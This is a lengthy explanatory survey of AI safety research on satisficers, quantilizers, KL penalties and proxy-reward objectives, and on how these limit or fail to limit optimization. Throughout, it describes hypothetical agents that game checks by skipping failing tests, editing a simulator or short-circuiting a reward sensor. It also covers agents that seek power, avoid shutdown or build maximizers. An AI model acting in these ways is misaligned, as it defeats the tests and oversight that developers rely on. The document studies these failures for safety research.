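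A commenter on the same post pointed out another odd consequence of the definition. A gamble with a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected total of ten, so it satisfies an agent that wants nine, even though the agent will almost certainly end up with none. The commenter suggested counting no more than nine paperclips in any outcome. The agent would then reject the gamble, but capping the utility brings back the problem of the pink car. As Armstrong notes, an agent with a bounded utility may obsessively count the paperclips it already has.

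Another idea in the discussion, meant to make satisficing safe, was to require that the agent's expected utility never later fall below the threshold. A reply pointed out that the agent could work around this rule by reaching the threshold and then blinding itself or switching itself off, since its expectation cannot fall if it receives no new information.

### Undefined behaviour and reflective stability

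LessWrong's *Satisficer* page lists three more posts that Armstrong wrote on the subject in March 2015. In the first, he argued that the real problem is that nobody has defined what a satisficer does. The definition doesn't mention doing the minimum required, although people imagine an agent that does just that. In his example, an agent needs an expected utility of 0.5 and can get it by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. To meet this threshold, it could press the button and stop, but it could also turn itself into a maximizer of nearly anything, provided that the button still gets pressed, or send out another agent to convert the universe into cream cheese and then press the button. Designers who want the agent to make little effort or have little impact have to build that in.

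This objection is more serious than the one from 2011 because it applies whenever nothing in the rule counts against becoming a maximizer, even if the agent has no reason to become one.

Arbital puts the same point in terms of reflective stability. An agent is reflectively stable if it would not choose to build, or replace itself with, a different kind of agent. A satisficer is reflectively consistent, because it can approve of building another satisficer, but it isn't reflectively stable, because it can also approve of building a maximizer. A proof that a satisficer is safe may therefore stop applying after the agent first changes itself.

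Preventing an agent from editing its own code would not fully solve this, because the agent could still add a little optimization to its surroundings without building a whole new agent. Arbital gives the example of installing a thermostat, which forces one part of the world to a particular temperature. In much of an agent's thinking, taking the highest-ranked solution is also just as easy as taking a random good one. A coding agent that needs a delivery schedule, for example, can call a standard optimizing program in one line. Designing the agent to avoid unnecessary effort is no protection either. Arbital notes that a sufficiently intelligent human who wanted to save effort might eventually build an AI to do the work, and such an agent could do the same.

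Some agents do have a reason not to become maximizers. In 2017 Armstrong described a class of them, for which more expected utility is not always better. A commenter on his 2011 post had given the simple example of an agent that scores 1 if its expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11 and 0 otherwise. A paperclip maximizer would overshoot the range, so this agent would rather stay as it is. The range has to apply to the expected number, because an agent that scored 1 for actually having nine or ten paperclips would be a zero-one agent again and would keep trying to make that more certain. Even with a range on the expected number, the objection from 2015 still applies, since the agent could build a maximizer of something other than paperclips and stay inside its range.

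### Turner's result on satisficers and power

The arguments so far concern what satisficers might turn into, but Alexander Turner's work suggests that an ordinary satisficer may already be dangerous. In 2021, he and several colleagues showed that, for most reward functions, the best policy keeps options open and avoids shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli found in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) that the agent doesn't have to be a maximizer for this to hold. The important property is that the agent is retargetable, meaning that changing its utility function can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another.

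A satisficer, as they define it, picks with equal probability from the outcomes whose expected utility reaches a threshold. Let *A* be the outcomes it can reach without seeking power and *B* the outcomes it can reach by seeking it. Suppose *B* contains *n* copies of *A*, meaning that swapping the labels of outcomes can move *A* onto *n* different parts of *B* while leaving the full set of options unchanged. Then, for any utility function, at least *n* times as many reassignments of its values among the outcomes make the agent more likely to choose from *B* as make it more likely to choose from *A*.

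In their small example, Pac-Man can die to a ghost at once, or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. The three endings have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and the satisficer accepts any ending above a threshold of 3. There are six ways to assign the utilities. In two of them, death gets 0 and the satisficer always survives. In the other four, death is one of two acceptable endings and has a 50% chance. No assignment makes death more likely than survival.

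Averaged over the six assignments, the satisficer, a maximizer and an agent that picks one of the three endings at random all survive two-thirds of the time, because two of the three endings involve surviving. The theorem covers any agent whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of its options, including one that minimizes utility. It is therefore weak evidence about whether weaker search helps.

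The agent must still be competent enough to reach the outcome it picks. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving, where choosing a random destination is very different from turning the steering wheel at random. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game full of traps, an early deep-learning agent called DQN could not get out of the first room whatever its reward, so it was not retargetable. Better algorithms can explore more of the game and are more retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli also say that their results don't prove that anyone will build agents that seek power over people, and are not worrying if the agent's goals match human interests.

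The most questionable assumption is that every reassignment of the utilities counts equally, because designers don't assign utilities at random. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes this objection to the 2021 theorem and expects many of his points to carry over to later versions. He imagines someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would make this person a robber, but that doesn't mean it is only luck that they aren't one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options greatly increases the number of reassignments that favour crime, but hardly makes this person more likely to commit a crime.

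Thorstad also replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, where an agent can move around forever but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Turner could accept this, but then designers could avoid the danger by telling agents about Dreamland. He could instead reply that a sophisticated agent would value all those states about equally, but then he could no longer argue from the number of states that agents avoid shutdown.

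Thorstad's objection to predicting what a particular agent will do from the number of possible utility functions is a good one. It is less reassuring for someone who uses Turner's satisficer on a fixed task, where the relevant count is how many acceptable outcomes involve a workaround. If the satisficer chooses uniformly among acceptable outcomes, its chance of choosing a workaround is the same kind of ratio as *p*/(*p* + *g*), except that all outcomes are weighted equally instead of by how often a human or a pretrained model would produce them. Strange outcomes that nobody would ordinarily think of then count as much as normal ones, and there may be far more of them.

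### Aiming for a range

Jobst Heitzig leads SatisfIA, a project at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research that designs agents with no objective to maximize. Each agent has aspirations, which are constraints on the results it should produce. In the simplest version, it must make the expected total of some quantity equal a target. An expected-utility satisficer may exceed its threshold by any amount, but this agent must avoid overshooting its target.

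The agent first calculates the lowest and highest expected totals it could achieve from each situation. Any target between them is feasible. It then picks one action that would give too little and one that would give too much, and chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the expected total equal the target. For example, a shopper who wants an expected five apples, in a shop that sells packs of three, can buy two packs with probability 2/3 and one pack with probability 1/3. If the task has further steps, the agent rescales its target after each one to what is still achievable. The project proved that this method always meets a feasible target, provided that the agent's model of the world is correct. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to several quantities at once.

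Meeting a target on average can still be disastrous. In the project's example, an agent has to return the Earth's average temperature to its pre-industrial level. It could randomize between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect, with the odds chosen so that the expected temperature is exactly on target.

Safety therefore depends on how the agent chooses among the plans that meet the target. A maximizing goal usually leaves only one plan, or a few that are about equally good, while an aspiration leaves many. The project chooses among these using separate safety criteria, such as how much a plan changes the world or how much power it gives the agent. These criteria are hard to design. In one exercise, an agent had a week to collect 14 apples and could harvest no more than six a day. Under one simple criterion meant to avoid extreme actions, the agent harvested the maximum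 on each of the first two days. Under another, it did nothing for four days and then had to harvest the maximum on each of the last two days. Both criteria were based only on the next step, and the project has since turned to criteria that also cover later steps.

The researchers also advise against choosing the plan with the best possible safety score. They would rather have their agents choose with some randomness among the plans that score well on safety. If they have left something out of the score, minimizing measured risk would be another case of optimizing a flawed proxy. Arbital describes the same problem for agents that try to have little impact. An agent that pushed its measured side effects as close to zero as possible could break a measure with even a subtle flaw.

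This is also the basis of the project's reply to Turner. His argument seems to assume that the agent chooses uniformly at random from the acceptable plans, which the project doesn't propose. It also doesn't recommend plain satisficers or quantilizers, a related formal design that picks randomly among the better options, because dangerous plans may be too common for a random choice to avoid them. The reply holds against Turner and Tadepalli's theorem because the theorem covers only choices that depend solely on expected utility, and a criterion that also considers how much a plan changes the world falls outside it. A target range alone would still fall under the theorem, so the safety criteria have to provide nearly all the protection.

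Suppose the designers of the coding task want an expected 95 to 98 passed tests instead of at least 95. This range excludes the workaround that reports 100, but an agent could skip only some of the failing tests and report 97, the same as the honest repair. The agent would then need a safety criterion that separates the two plans, and a criterion that measures changes to files might well favour the workaround, since it changes only one line.

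SatisfIA also leaves reflective stability open. It notes that an agent could meet its target by getting another agent to maximize, and that a rule against this is outside the project's present scope. It also assumes that engineers write the decision rule by hand and that the rule is not learned in training. This excludes designs in which a single trained network both models the world and chooses the actions, as in most language-model agents.

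## Quantilization: choosing at random among the better options

A satisficer that takes the first acceptable option is safe only if its search begins among sensible ones. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer, whose definition includes the starting point. It has a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take in its place, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. The quantilizer ranks these actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks one at random. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced her work ahead of a 2016 workshop, describes the quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

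### The definition and the guarantee

A quantilizer ranks actions by score and, starting from the top, adds up their base probabilities *D*(*a*) until the total reaches *q*. It chooses each of these actions with probability *D*(*a*)/*q* and never chooses a lower-ranked one. If the last action would take the total past *q*, only the part of its base probability needed to reach *q* counts. With *q* = 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. As *q* shrinks toward zero, it approaches a maximizer that can choose only actions with nonzero base probability.

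If *Q*(*a*) is the quantilizer's probability of choosing *a*, the definition limits every action:

*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q*

Now suppose each action also has a hidden cost *c*(*a*), which is zero or more and which the utility function leaves out. Multiplying both sides by the cost and adding up over all actions gives

E(*c*, under the quantilizer) ≤ E(*c*, under the base distribution)/*q*

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has at most 10 times the expected hidden cost of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. This limit holds even if nobody knows what the hidden costs are. Unlike a patch, which works only if the designers can describe the bad action, it also covers actions they have never thought of, as long as people rarely take them.

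Taylor also proved that quantilizing gets the highest expected score of any strategy that keeps expected hidden cost within 1/*q* times the base level, whatever the costs turn out to be. The cost might be zero for every action except one, and that one could be any action. To guarantee the limit, the agent must therefore choose no action more than 1/*q* times as often as the base distribution does. It gets the highest expected score by starting at the top of the ranking and giving each action as much probability as allowed until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what a quantilizer does.

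The theorem assumes that hidden costs are never negative and that the designers know nothing about which plans have them. Designers who know, for example, that plans involving deleted files tend to be costly can do better by using that knowledge. The result is also useful only if the base distribution's own hidden cost is small enough to remain acceptable after multiplication.

If the average hidden cost in the base distribution is *k*, the quantilizer's true performance is at least its average score minus *k*/*q*, so hidden costs can reduce performance more when *q* is smaller. In the invented example below, scores in the base distribution are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and *k* is 0.5.

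| *q* | Average score | Largest expected hidden cost | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 50 | 0.5 | 49.5 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 5 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 50 | 49.5 |
| 0.001 | 99.95 | 500 | −400 |

Here *q* = 0.1 gives the best guarantee, and *q* = 0.01 is no better than imitation. Once the score is near its maximum, cutting *q* tenfold adds almost nothing to it but still multiplies the possible harm by ten. If *k* were 5 instead of 0.5, even *q* = 0.1 would guarantee only 45, the same as imitation. Designers have to choose *q* without knowing *k*, because *k* measures the things they left out.

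### Why building a maximizer is a poor way to quantilize

A satisficer can approve of building a maximizer, because a maximizer will reach the threshold. A quantilizer ranks "build a maximizer and let it decide" alongside its other actions. That action may have the highest expected utility, but if a person would take it one time in a billion, a 0.01-quantilizer takes it at most one time in ten million. MIRI notes that maximizing may be a good way to satisfice but is not necessarily an effective way to quantilize. This is because a quantilizer has to spread its choices in proportion to the base distribution instead of always taking the top option.

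This protection depends entirely on how rarely the people the agent imitates delegate to a maximizer. Programmers call optimizing software all the time, so a base distribution drawn from programmers gives that action a substantial probability. Quantilization does not itself rule out using a maximizer, so a quantilizer is more reflectively stable than a satisficer only where people would find it strange to hand the task to a maximizer.

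### Workarounds that people rarely use

In the worked example on search, workarounds made up 1 in 10,000 of the base distribution and outscored every permitted option. A 0.01-quantilizer keeps the top 1% of that distribution. This top 1% includes all the workarounds, which make up 1 in 100 of the options kept, so the agent chooses a workaround 1% of the time. This is the maximum, since workarounds with lower scores might not reach the top 1%. The last column shows the chance of at least one workaround in 100 independent decisions, if every decision carries the maximum chance.

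| *q* | Strength, in bits | Ceiling per decision | At least one in 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 1% | 63% |
| 0.001 | 10.0 | 10% | over 99.9% |
| 0.0001 | 13.3 | 100% | 100% |

An agent that is 99% safe on each decision thus has a 63% chance of using a workaround at least once in 100 decisions, compared with 1% for the person it imitates. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the workaround does. A company can probably tolerate one skipped test in 100 repairs, but not one disaster in 100 decisions.

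Taking the best of 100 samples has the same 1% ceiling, because it also makes no option more than 100 times as likely as before. The quantilizer scores slightly higher for the same risk. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, it averages 99.5, compared with 99.0 for the best of 100 samples. More importantly, the quantilizer's *q* is fixed. A patch that covers 90% of the workarounds lowers the ceiling from 1% to 0.1% per decision, and the agent does not draw ten times as many options to compensate. Patches therefore remain useful against a quantilizer, even when a close substitute for the forbidden option exists.

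### Workarounds that people use often

The limit is much less useful when people use the workaround themselves. The coding agent that must not edit the test files could instead skip the failing tests through a settings file. If 20% of programmers would do this, and it scores higher than any honest repair, a 0.1-quantilizer does it every time, because the top tenth of the base distribution contains nothing else. In general the limit is *p*/*q*, where *p* is the workaround's base probability, so it rules nothing out once *p* is as large as *q*.

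The inequality still holds in this case. One programmer in five uses this workaround and the agent always does, so the expected harm from it rises only fivefold. An action this common is also unlikely to be catastrophic, because its effects would already be familiar. But some habits are harmless only because they are occasional. Tests can still protect a project when a few people skip them, because other people's work eventually exposes the fault, but not when an agent skips the failing ones on every repair.

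*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) contains a small numerical example of the same problem. It starts from a base distribution with an average true reward of about 0.31 and compares two faulty proxies. With the first, which overrates outputs that are rare in the base distribution, a limited form of optimization that can shift the distribution only so far raises the true reward to 0.60. With the second, which overrates an output that is already common, the same method reaches a proxy reward of 0.87 while the true reward falls to about 0.04. The method is not a quantilizer, but it has the same weakness, because weak search easily finds a mistake that is common in the base distribution.

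In such a case, if a workaround has a base probability of 20%, patches would have to catch 99.95% of its forms to bring it down to the 1% ceiling at *q* = 0.01. Designers could instead remove the workaround from the demonstrations, but they would have to recognize it first, which is the same problem they had with prohibitions. High base probabilities are probably common, since even the untrained model in Liu and colleagues' experiment came up with many known loopholes.

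### When hidden benefits break the guarantee

Taylor's theorem assumes that hidden effects can only be harmful. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) allows them to be beneficial too. Carey split true performance into an explicit reward, which the agent knows, and an implicit reward, which it doesn't. He assumed that the demonstrators lose no more than *k* in implicit reward on average. They can therefore leave something out of the explicit reward, as long as their own behaviour mostly accounts for it.

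If the implicit reward has an upper limit, quantilizing still gives the best guarantee, even though single actions may be arbitrarily bad. If it has a lower limit but no upper limit, either pure optimization or pure imitation gives a better guarantee than any quantilizer with *q* between 0 and 1. If it has no limit in either direction, only imitation gives any guarantee.

An example with two actions illustrates the last result. Suppose people choose A and B equally often, and A does a million units of hidden good while B does a million units of hidden harm. The two cancel out, so the demonstrations look harmless on average. If B scores slightly higher on the explicit reward, a 0.5-quantilizer always chooses B, which keeps the harm and loses the good that offset it. Enormous hidden harm breaks the guarantee only when enormous hidden good masks it in the demonstrators' average, because otherwise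 the harm would show up in that average.

Taylor acknowledged this problem. MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. This may be true of any agent whose everyday choices have large long-term effects. An upper limit on hidden benefits is much more plausible for a bounded task such as repairing a program.

### Carey's experiments

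Carey also built three simulated tasks in which the explicit reward was misleading. In Mountain Car, the real aim is to get a car to the finish as quickly as possible, but the explicit reward is how far right the car is at each step. In Hopper, a simulated robot should hop forward for as long as possible, but the explicit reward is how far it leans forward. In Video Pinball, an Atari game, the explicit reward is the game score. A player can collect points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, so Carey subtracted a penalty from the true reward whenever the ball was stuck there.

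People supplied 901 demonstration runs of Mountain Car, 3,835 of Hopper and 380 of Video Pinball. For each task, Carey trained one neural network to imitate all the runs and trained each quantilizer to imitate only the top fraction *q*, ranked by explicit reward. For comparison, a reinforcement-learning agent maximized the explicit reward. The paper's description of its methods says *q* ranged from 0.125 to 0.5, but the plotted results are for 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. The clearest success depends on using 0.01.

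The optimizers gamed all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers got a higher true reward than the optimizers on every task, but their results against plain imitation were mixed. In Hopper, the 0.01-quantilizer clearly beat the imitator, while those with a larger *q* barely improved on it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is true of the optimizers but overstates the results as a whole.

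Quantilizing also helped most in Hopper, which isn't what the theory would suggest, since Video Pinball is the only task where the implicit reward has an upper limit and Taylor's guarantee applies. One reason is probably that leaning forward was correlated with better performance in the human runs, so the best-ranked runs were also good ones. Another may be that the top 1% of runs contains about 38 demonstrations for Hopper but only about four for Video Pinball, which is very little for a deep network to learn from. Carey points out that the guarantee covers an exact quantilizer, and these networks only approximated one from a sample.

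### Quantilizing a sequence of actions

Most agents take many actions in a row, and the result depends on all of them. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents that move between states and see a reward in each. Some states are corrupt and show a false reward. In the paper's example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading.

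Their simplest quantilizing agent explores every state, picks at random from those whose observed reward is at least *δ*, and stays there. If at most a share *r* of all states is corrupt, and *δ* is set to 1 − √*r*, the agent's long-run loss compared with the best possible policy is at most

1 − (1 − √*r*)²

on a scale from 0 to 1. With 0.1% of states corrupt, this is about 0.06. Under the same assumptions, an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent can lose almost everything, because the state it likes best may be the corrupt one. So can an agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward.

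The analysis generously assumes that the agent can never get trapped, that it can stay wherever it likes, and that states with a high true reward are plentiful. The agent also has no human base distribution. It gives equal weight to every state above a threshold, so it is closer to Turner and Tadepalli's satisficer than to Taylor's agent. Randomizing helps because the corrupt states are exactly the ones a maximizer seeks out. Everitt and colleagues say it would achieve nothing if the corruption fell on states at random.

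The problem is harder without the assumption that the agent can stay in one state. The method can be extended by choosing at random among policies with a high reward, where a policy is a complete rule for what to do in each state. But there may be thousands of ways to walk to the shower and back, all earning a high reward from the same corrupt state, so a random choice nearly always leads to the shower. Workarounds can cause the same problem. If an agent can skip a test in 500 slightly different ways and repair the program in only five, choosing among successful plans with equal probability gives almost no protection.

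Everitt and colleagues solve this by requiring the candidate policies to earn their rewards from separate sets of states, and by favouring policies that draw on more states. This gives a similar, though often much weaker, bound on the loss. They describe this agent as "for theoretical purposes only", because it would have to estimate the value of every policy.

Taylor's version has its own difficulty with sequences of decisions. Suppose an agent makes two decisions with *q* = 1/8. If it ranks pairs of actions and quantilizes once, no pair becomes more than 8 times as likely. If it quantilizes each decision separately, some pairs become 64 times as likely. The difference matters when harm comes from a combination of actions. In a hypothetical case from the early discussion, an agent buys or sells one share every minute. Another computer records each choice as a 1 or a 0 and, after a million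 choices, runs the record as a program. Every trade is ordinary, but one sequence would launch a dangerous AI. An agent that quantilized each trade separately would have no reason to produce that sequence, so the example shows only that limiting each action does not limit what a long series of actions can do.

When harms add up, separate decisions are less of a problem. In the example with rare workarounds, quantilizing each of 100 decisions at *q* = 0.1 gives about a 10% chance of at least one workaround, and quantilizing the whole series once at *q* = 0.1 gives almost the same maximum chance. In *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, Vanessa Kosoy (2018) assumed that harms are independent in this way to extend quantilization to sequential problems with a finite number of states. Her algorithm's running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, so under that assumption quantilizing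 is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization.

### Tests closer to language models

Research on language models since 2019 has mostly tested methods related to the quantilizer. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) examines a common set-up in which a filter rejects unsafe answers and the system takes the highest-scoring answer that remains. In its toy simulation, 39% of candidates are safe, 60% are unsafe and rejected by the filter, and 1% are unsafe but pass it. The learned reward used for scoring sometimes greatly overrates the unsafe ones. The share of accepted answers that were unsafe rose from 2.3% with one candidate to 99.96% with 8,192, while the average true reward fell from 0.79 to 0.20.

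The paper compares this with choosing at random among the candidates that pass the filter. That rule picks an unsafe answer about one time in 40, however many candidates there are, because 40% of candidates pass and 1% are unsafe answers that pass. But it makes no use of the reward. A 0.1-quantilizer on the accepted answers would fall in between, picking an unsafe answer at most 25% of the time. Even its 3.3 bits of search can therefore make a 1% gap in the filter a serious problem.

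Developers also train models to imitate their own successful attempts. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) analyses this method, which is close to quantilizing if "success" means a score in the top fraction *q*. When the score is only a proxy, the gain relative to using real success as the criterion is

√(*Ĩ*/*I*) × *ρ*

*I* measures how strongly the choice of action influences real success, and *Ĩ* how strongly it influences the proxy. The correlation *ρ* shows whether actions that are good for the proxy also tend to be good for real success. A proxy that actions influence strongly can make up for a weaker correlation, but if *ρ* is negative, the training makes the model worse. The formula is poor at detecting rare workarounds, because *ρ* is an average over the base distribution, where they have little weight.

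Two other approaches address the same weakness. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) looks for the amount of selection at which the true reward peaks, using best-of-*n* sampling and variants that add randomness. In a toy example, its method stopped exactly at the peak. Finding the peak requires some information about the true reward, which a quantilizer doesn't need. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the score of unusual answers because a learned reward may be accurate only for typical ones. It doesn't keep the whole selection close to the base distribution, so a system can search harder among familiar kinds of answer, but a workaround that is itself typical gets no penalty.

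### Whether anyone can trust the base distribution

LessWrong's page *Quantilization* describes quantilizers as more a theoretical tool than a practical design, partly because nobody can write down the full distribution of what a sensible person would do. Adam Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022) considers a substitute for that distribution: training a model on human text and asking it to describe how a good person would do the task. The model might instead describe someone who only believes he is good. Asking for an extremely capable person also makes bad outcomes more likely, such as a brilliant biologist inventing something with terrible side effects.

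Drawing many samples and keeping the best makes this worse. The highest-scoring answer out of a million may come from the model playing a character who is very unlikely to exist, or a deceptive AI that pretends to be a good biologist. Jermyn concluded that a quantilizer gains little over the model it samples from, because whatever makes it more powerful also makes it more dangerous.

One commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than other kinds of agent when the training distribution is safe and the task needs only light filtering, not to make such models safer. The same commenter thought an unsafe training distribution was a bigger problem than the statistical trade-off. Another said that the guarantee requires an upper limit on each action's hidden harm, and Jermyn answered that he doubted useful limits exist. Carey's theorems limit hidden benefits instead, but Jermyn's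 doubt may apply there too.

Taylor suggested targeted impact as a way around the trade-off. The designers require the quantilizer to have low impact only within a restricted domain that they specify. According to MIRI, this may bring much of the benefit of maximizing without a proportional increase in harm. Jermyn could not follow the argument, because the variant seemed to lead to the same algorithm under the same condition. He asked readers to explain it, but none of the commenters did.

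A different objection, from 2021, is that quantilizing amounts to limiting an agent's output. The critic argued that a quantilizer with *q* = 2⁻ⁿ does about as well as a perfect optimizer that must describe its strategy in roughly *n* bits. The optimizer can match the quantilizer by choosing from a fixed list of randomly generated strategies. About one in 2ⁿ of them is good enough, so the optimizer can give the position of the first good one in about *n* bits. Conversely, if the base distribution consists of random computer programs, any particular *n*-bit program comes up about once in 2ⁿ draws, so a quantilizer with a slightly smaller *q* must do at least as well as the best *n*-bit program. The critic counted quantilizers as a failure because, he or she said, MIRI had already found limits on an AI's output unsatisfactory.

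The second half of the argument holds only if short programs are common in the base distribution, and they are not common in human behaviour. A few hundred characters might be enough to start a dangerous program, but a quantilizer won't type them if no person would. The first half is right but less worrying than it sounds. A 0.01-quantilizer resembles an optimizer that can do little more than choose from a list of about 100 plans. If a sensible person might follow any of the 100, this is a strong restriction, and the safety comes from the list, as it does in Jermyn's account.

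### What the extra bits cost

Quantilizing by sampling also takes a lot of computation. To find an option in the top fraction *q*, an agent has to draw about 1/*q* samples, and it gains log₂(1/*q*) bits. Even a million samples give only about 20 bits. Jermyn doubted that this could compete with training a larger model for longer. The samples may also contain nothing remarkable. He noted that taking over the world and solving problems in quantum chemistry are both rare in the base distribution of a model that imitates good people, so the model is very unlikely to do either.

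A commenter suggested training a second model on the filtered answers, so that the sampling has to be done only once. Another proposed feeding a model's outputs back into its training data while continuing to ask for fairly good biology research. As the model's standard for "fairly good" rose, its answers would improve too. Jermyn accepted that gradual change might avoid a sudden jump to a deceptive AI, but he thought there could easily be a continuous path from an average human to a dangerous model.

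The arithmetic supports his concern. If each round trains the model on the better half of its own answers, no answer becomes more than twice as likely in that round. But the next round starts from the new model, so after ten rounds an answer can be 1,024 times as likely as it was at first. A workaround that originally had a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing could then appear about 10% of the time, even though each round used at most one bit of search.

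## Limiting how far training pushes a model

Developers can keep mild selection from building up over many rounds of training by measuring every change against the original model. In reinforcement learning on language models, they usually do this with a KL penalty, which subtracts more from the reward the further the model moves from the original.

### The KL penalty and early stopping

Let *π*₀ be the starting model, *π* the model in training and *U* the proxy reward. Training then aims for the highest value of

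E(*U*, under *π*) − *β* × KL(*π* ‖ *π*₀)

The strength parameter *β* is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of KL divergence. With a very large *β*, the model barely changes. As *β* approaches zero, the penalty disappears and the best policy is that of a maximizer.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, write out the distribution that does best under this objective. It gives each answer *x* the probability

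*π*(*x*) = *π*₀(*x*) exp(*U*(*x*)/*β*)/*Z*

where *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. An answer that scores *β* points more than another becomes about 2.7 times as likely relative to it.

In an invented example, a coding agent's starting model produces a failed repair half the time, an honest repair almost half the time, and a workaround once in 10,000 answers. These score 0, 1 and 2 on the proxy, respectively, but their true values are 0, 1 and −100. The fourth column shows the effect of a patch that removes 90% of the workarounds, and the last column gives the average true value without the patch.

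| *β* | Honest repair | Workaround | Workaround after the patch | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 50% | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.49 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.04% | 0.004% | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 0.13% | 0.01% | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 97% | 1.1% | 0.1% | −0.09 |
| 0.2 | 96% | 2.9% | 0.3% | −1.9 |
| 0.1 | 19% | 81% | 31% | −81 |

A moderate penalty makes the agent more useful at little risk. Once *β* is down to 0.25, honest repairs are close to their maximum, and lowering *β* further mostly produces workarounds. The patch helps, but lowering *β* from 0.1 to about 0.08 cancels its benefit.

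The table also shows that a KL penalty, unlike quantilization, can let a rare option become much more likely. At *β* = 0.25 the model has moved only about 0.6 nats from its starting point, yet the workaround has become more than 100 times as likely. A quantilizer that moved equally far would keep roughly the top half of the base distribution, so it could make no option more than about twice as likely. The KL penalty allows the larger increase because KL divergence is an average over everything the model does, and a large change in something rare adds very little to it.

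Early stopping ends training after a certain number of steps, which limits how far the model moves. It requires no penalty, but developers need to know when to stop, and a hack may already be becoming more common while it is still too rare to notice.

### How much information a safe objective needs

Whether developers need such limits depends on how bad the outcomes are without them. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies this for objectives that score only outcomes, not the actions that led to them.

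Marklund and colleagues consider a designer who has a true reward for every possible outcome and gives an agent a proxy reward, fixed in advance. The agent learns exactly how its environment works, then picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. They compare the result with two baselines. The first is the best policy anyone could choose while knowing nothing about the environment or the designer's values. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second is a perfectly informed agent that maximizes an arbitrary objective, which might rearrange the world into something nobody wants. They define a catastrophe as a result below a safety threshold set between the two baselines.

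Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy rewards it for keeping outages low and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds on the sensors, then modifies the simulator so that the code still passes. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can usually patch any one failure like this once they have identified it, but they argue, as Yudkowsky does, that there are too many possible failures to list and exclude in advance.

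Their main theorem gives the least information about the true reward, in bits, that a proxy must carry to keep the agent above the threshold:

information ≥ (1/*a*) × KL(*v* ‖ *u* + *σ*/2)

Here a capable agent has some chance of bringing about each particular outcome, averaged over possible environments, and *a* is the highest of these averages. The second factor is the KL divergence between two biased coins. The first lands heads with probability *v*, the safety threshold, and the second with probability *u* + *σ*/2, where *u* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximizes the best objective chosen without any information.

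A toy case shows where the two factors come from. Suppose one in 1,000 outcomes is safe and the rest are unsafe. The outcomes fall at random into a million groups, and the environment makes just one group attainable. The designer has to fix the proxy before anyone knows which one. The agent will pick the attainable outcome that the proxy ranks highest, so the top-ranked outcome in nearly every group has to be safe. With no information about which outcomes are safe, the top-ranked outcome would be safe one time in 1,000. Making it safe 90% of the time takes about 8.5 bits per group, or 8.5 million bits in all.

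The 8.5 million bits needed are only about a megabyte, but the designer would have to collect at least 8.5 million human comparisons to get them, because a comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit. Aouad and colleagues used up to 300,000 comparisons. However, a proxy built from a pretrained language model already draws on a great deal of human writing about what people want.

Marklund and colleagues expect realistic numbers to be much larger. They suggest that specifying a single outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designer might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. The terabyte estimate is probably too high. By their own interpretation, it should measure only the information needed to pick out some safe outcome, which can be far less than a complete description of one. If one outcome in a million is safe, 20 bits are enough.

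### Whether outcomes are valued independently

The theorem's most questionable assumption is that the designer values each outcome independently, so that learning about one reveals nothing about the others. Real preferences are correlated. Someone who objects to a blackout on Monday will also object to one on Tuesday, so a proxy that has learned the first objection can predict the second.

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and partly address it with a second theorem. They sort outcomes into cells, assume the designer values everything within a cell equally, and treat the cells as independent. The same bound then holds, except that *a* becomes the chance that the agent can reach a cell. They argue that this barely reduces the required information, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. If so, a cell is no easier to reach than a single outcome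 inside it.

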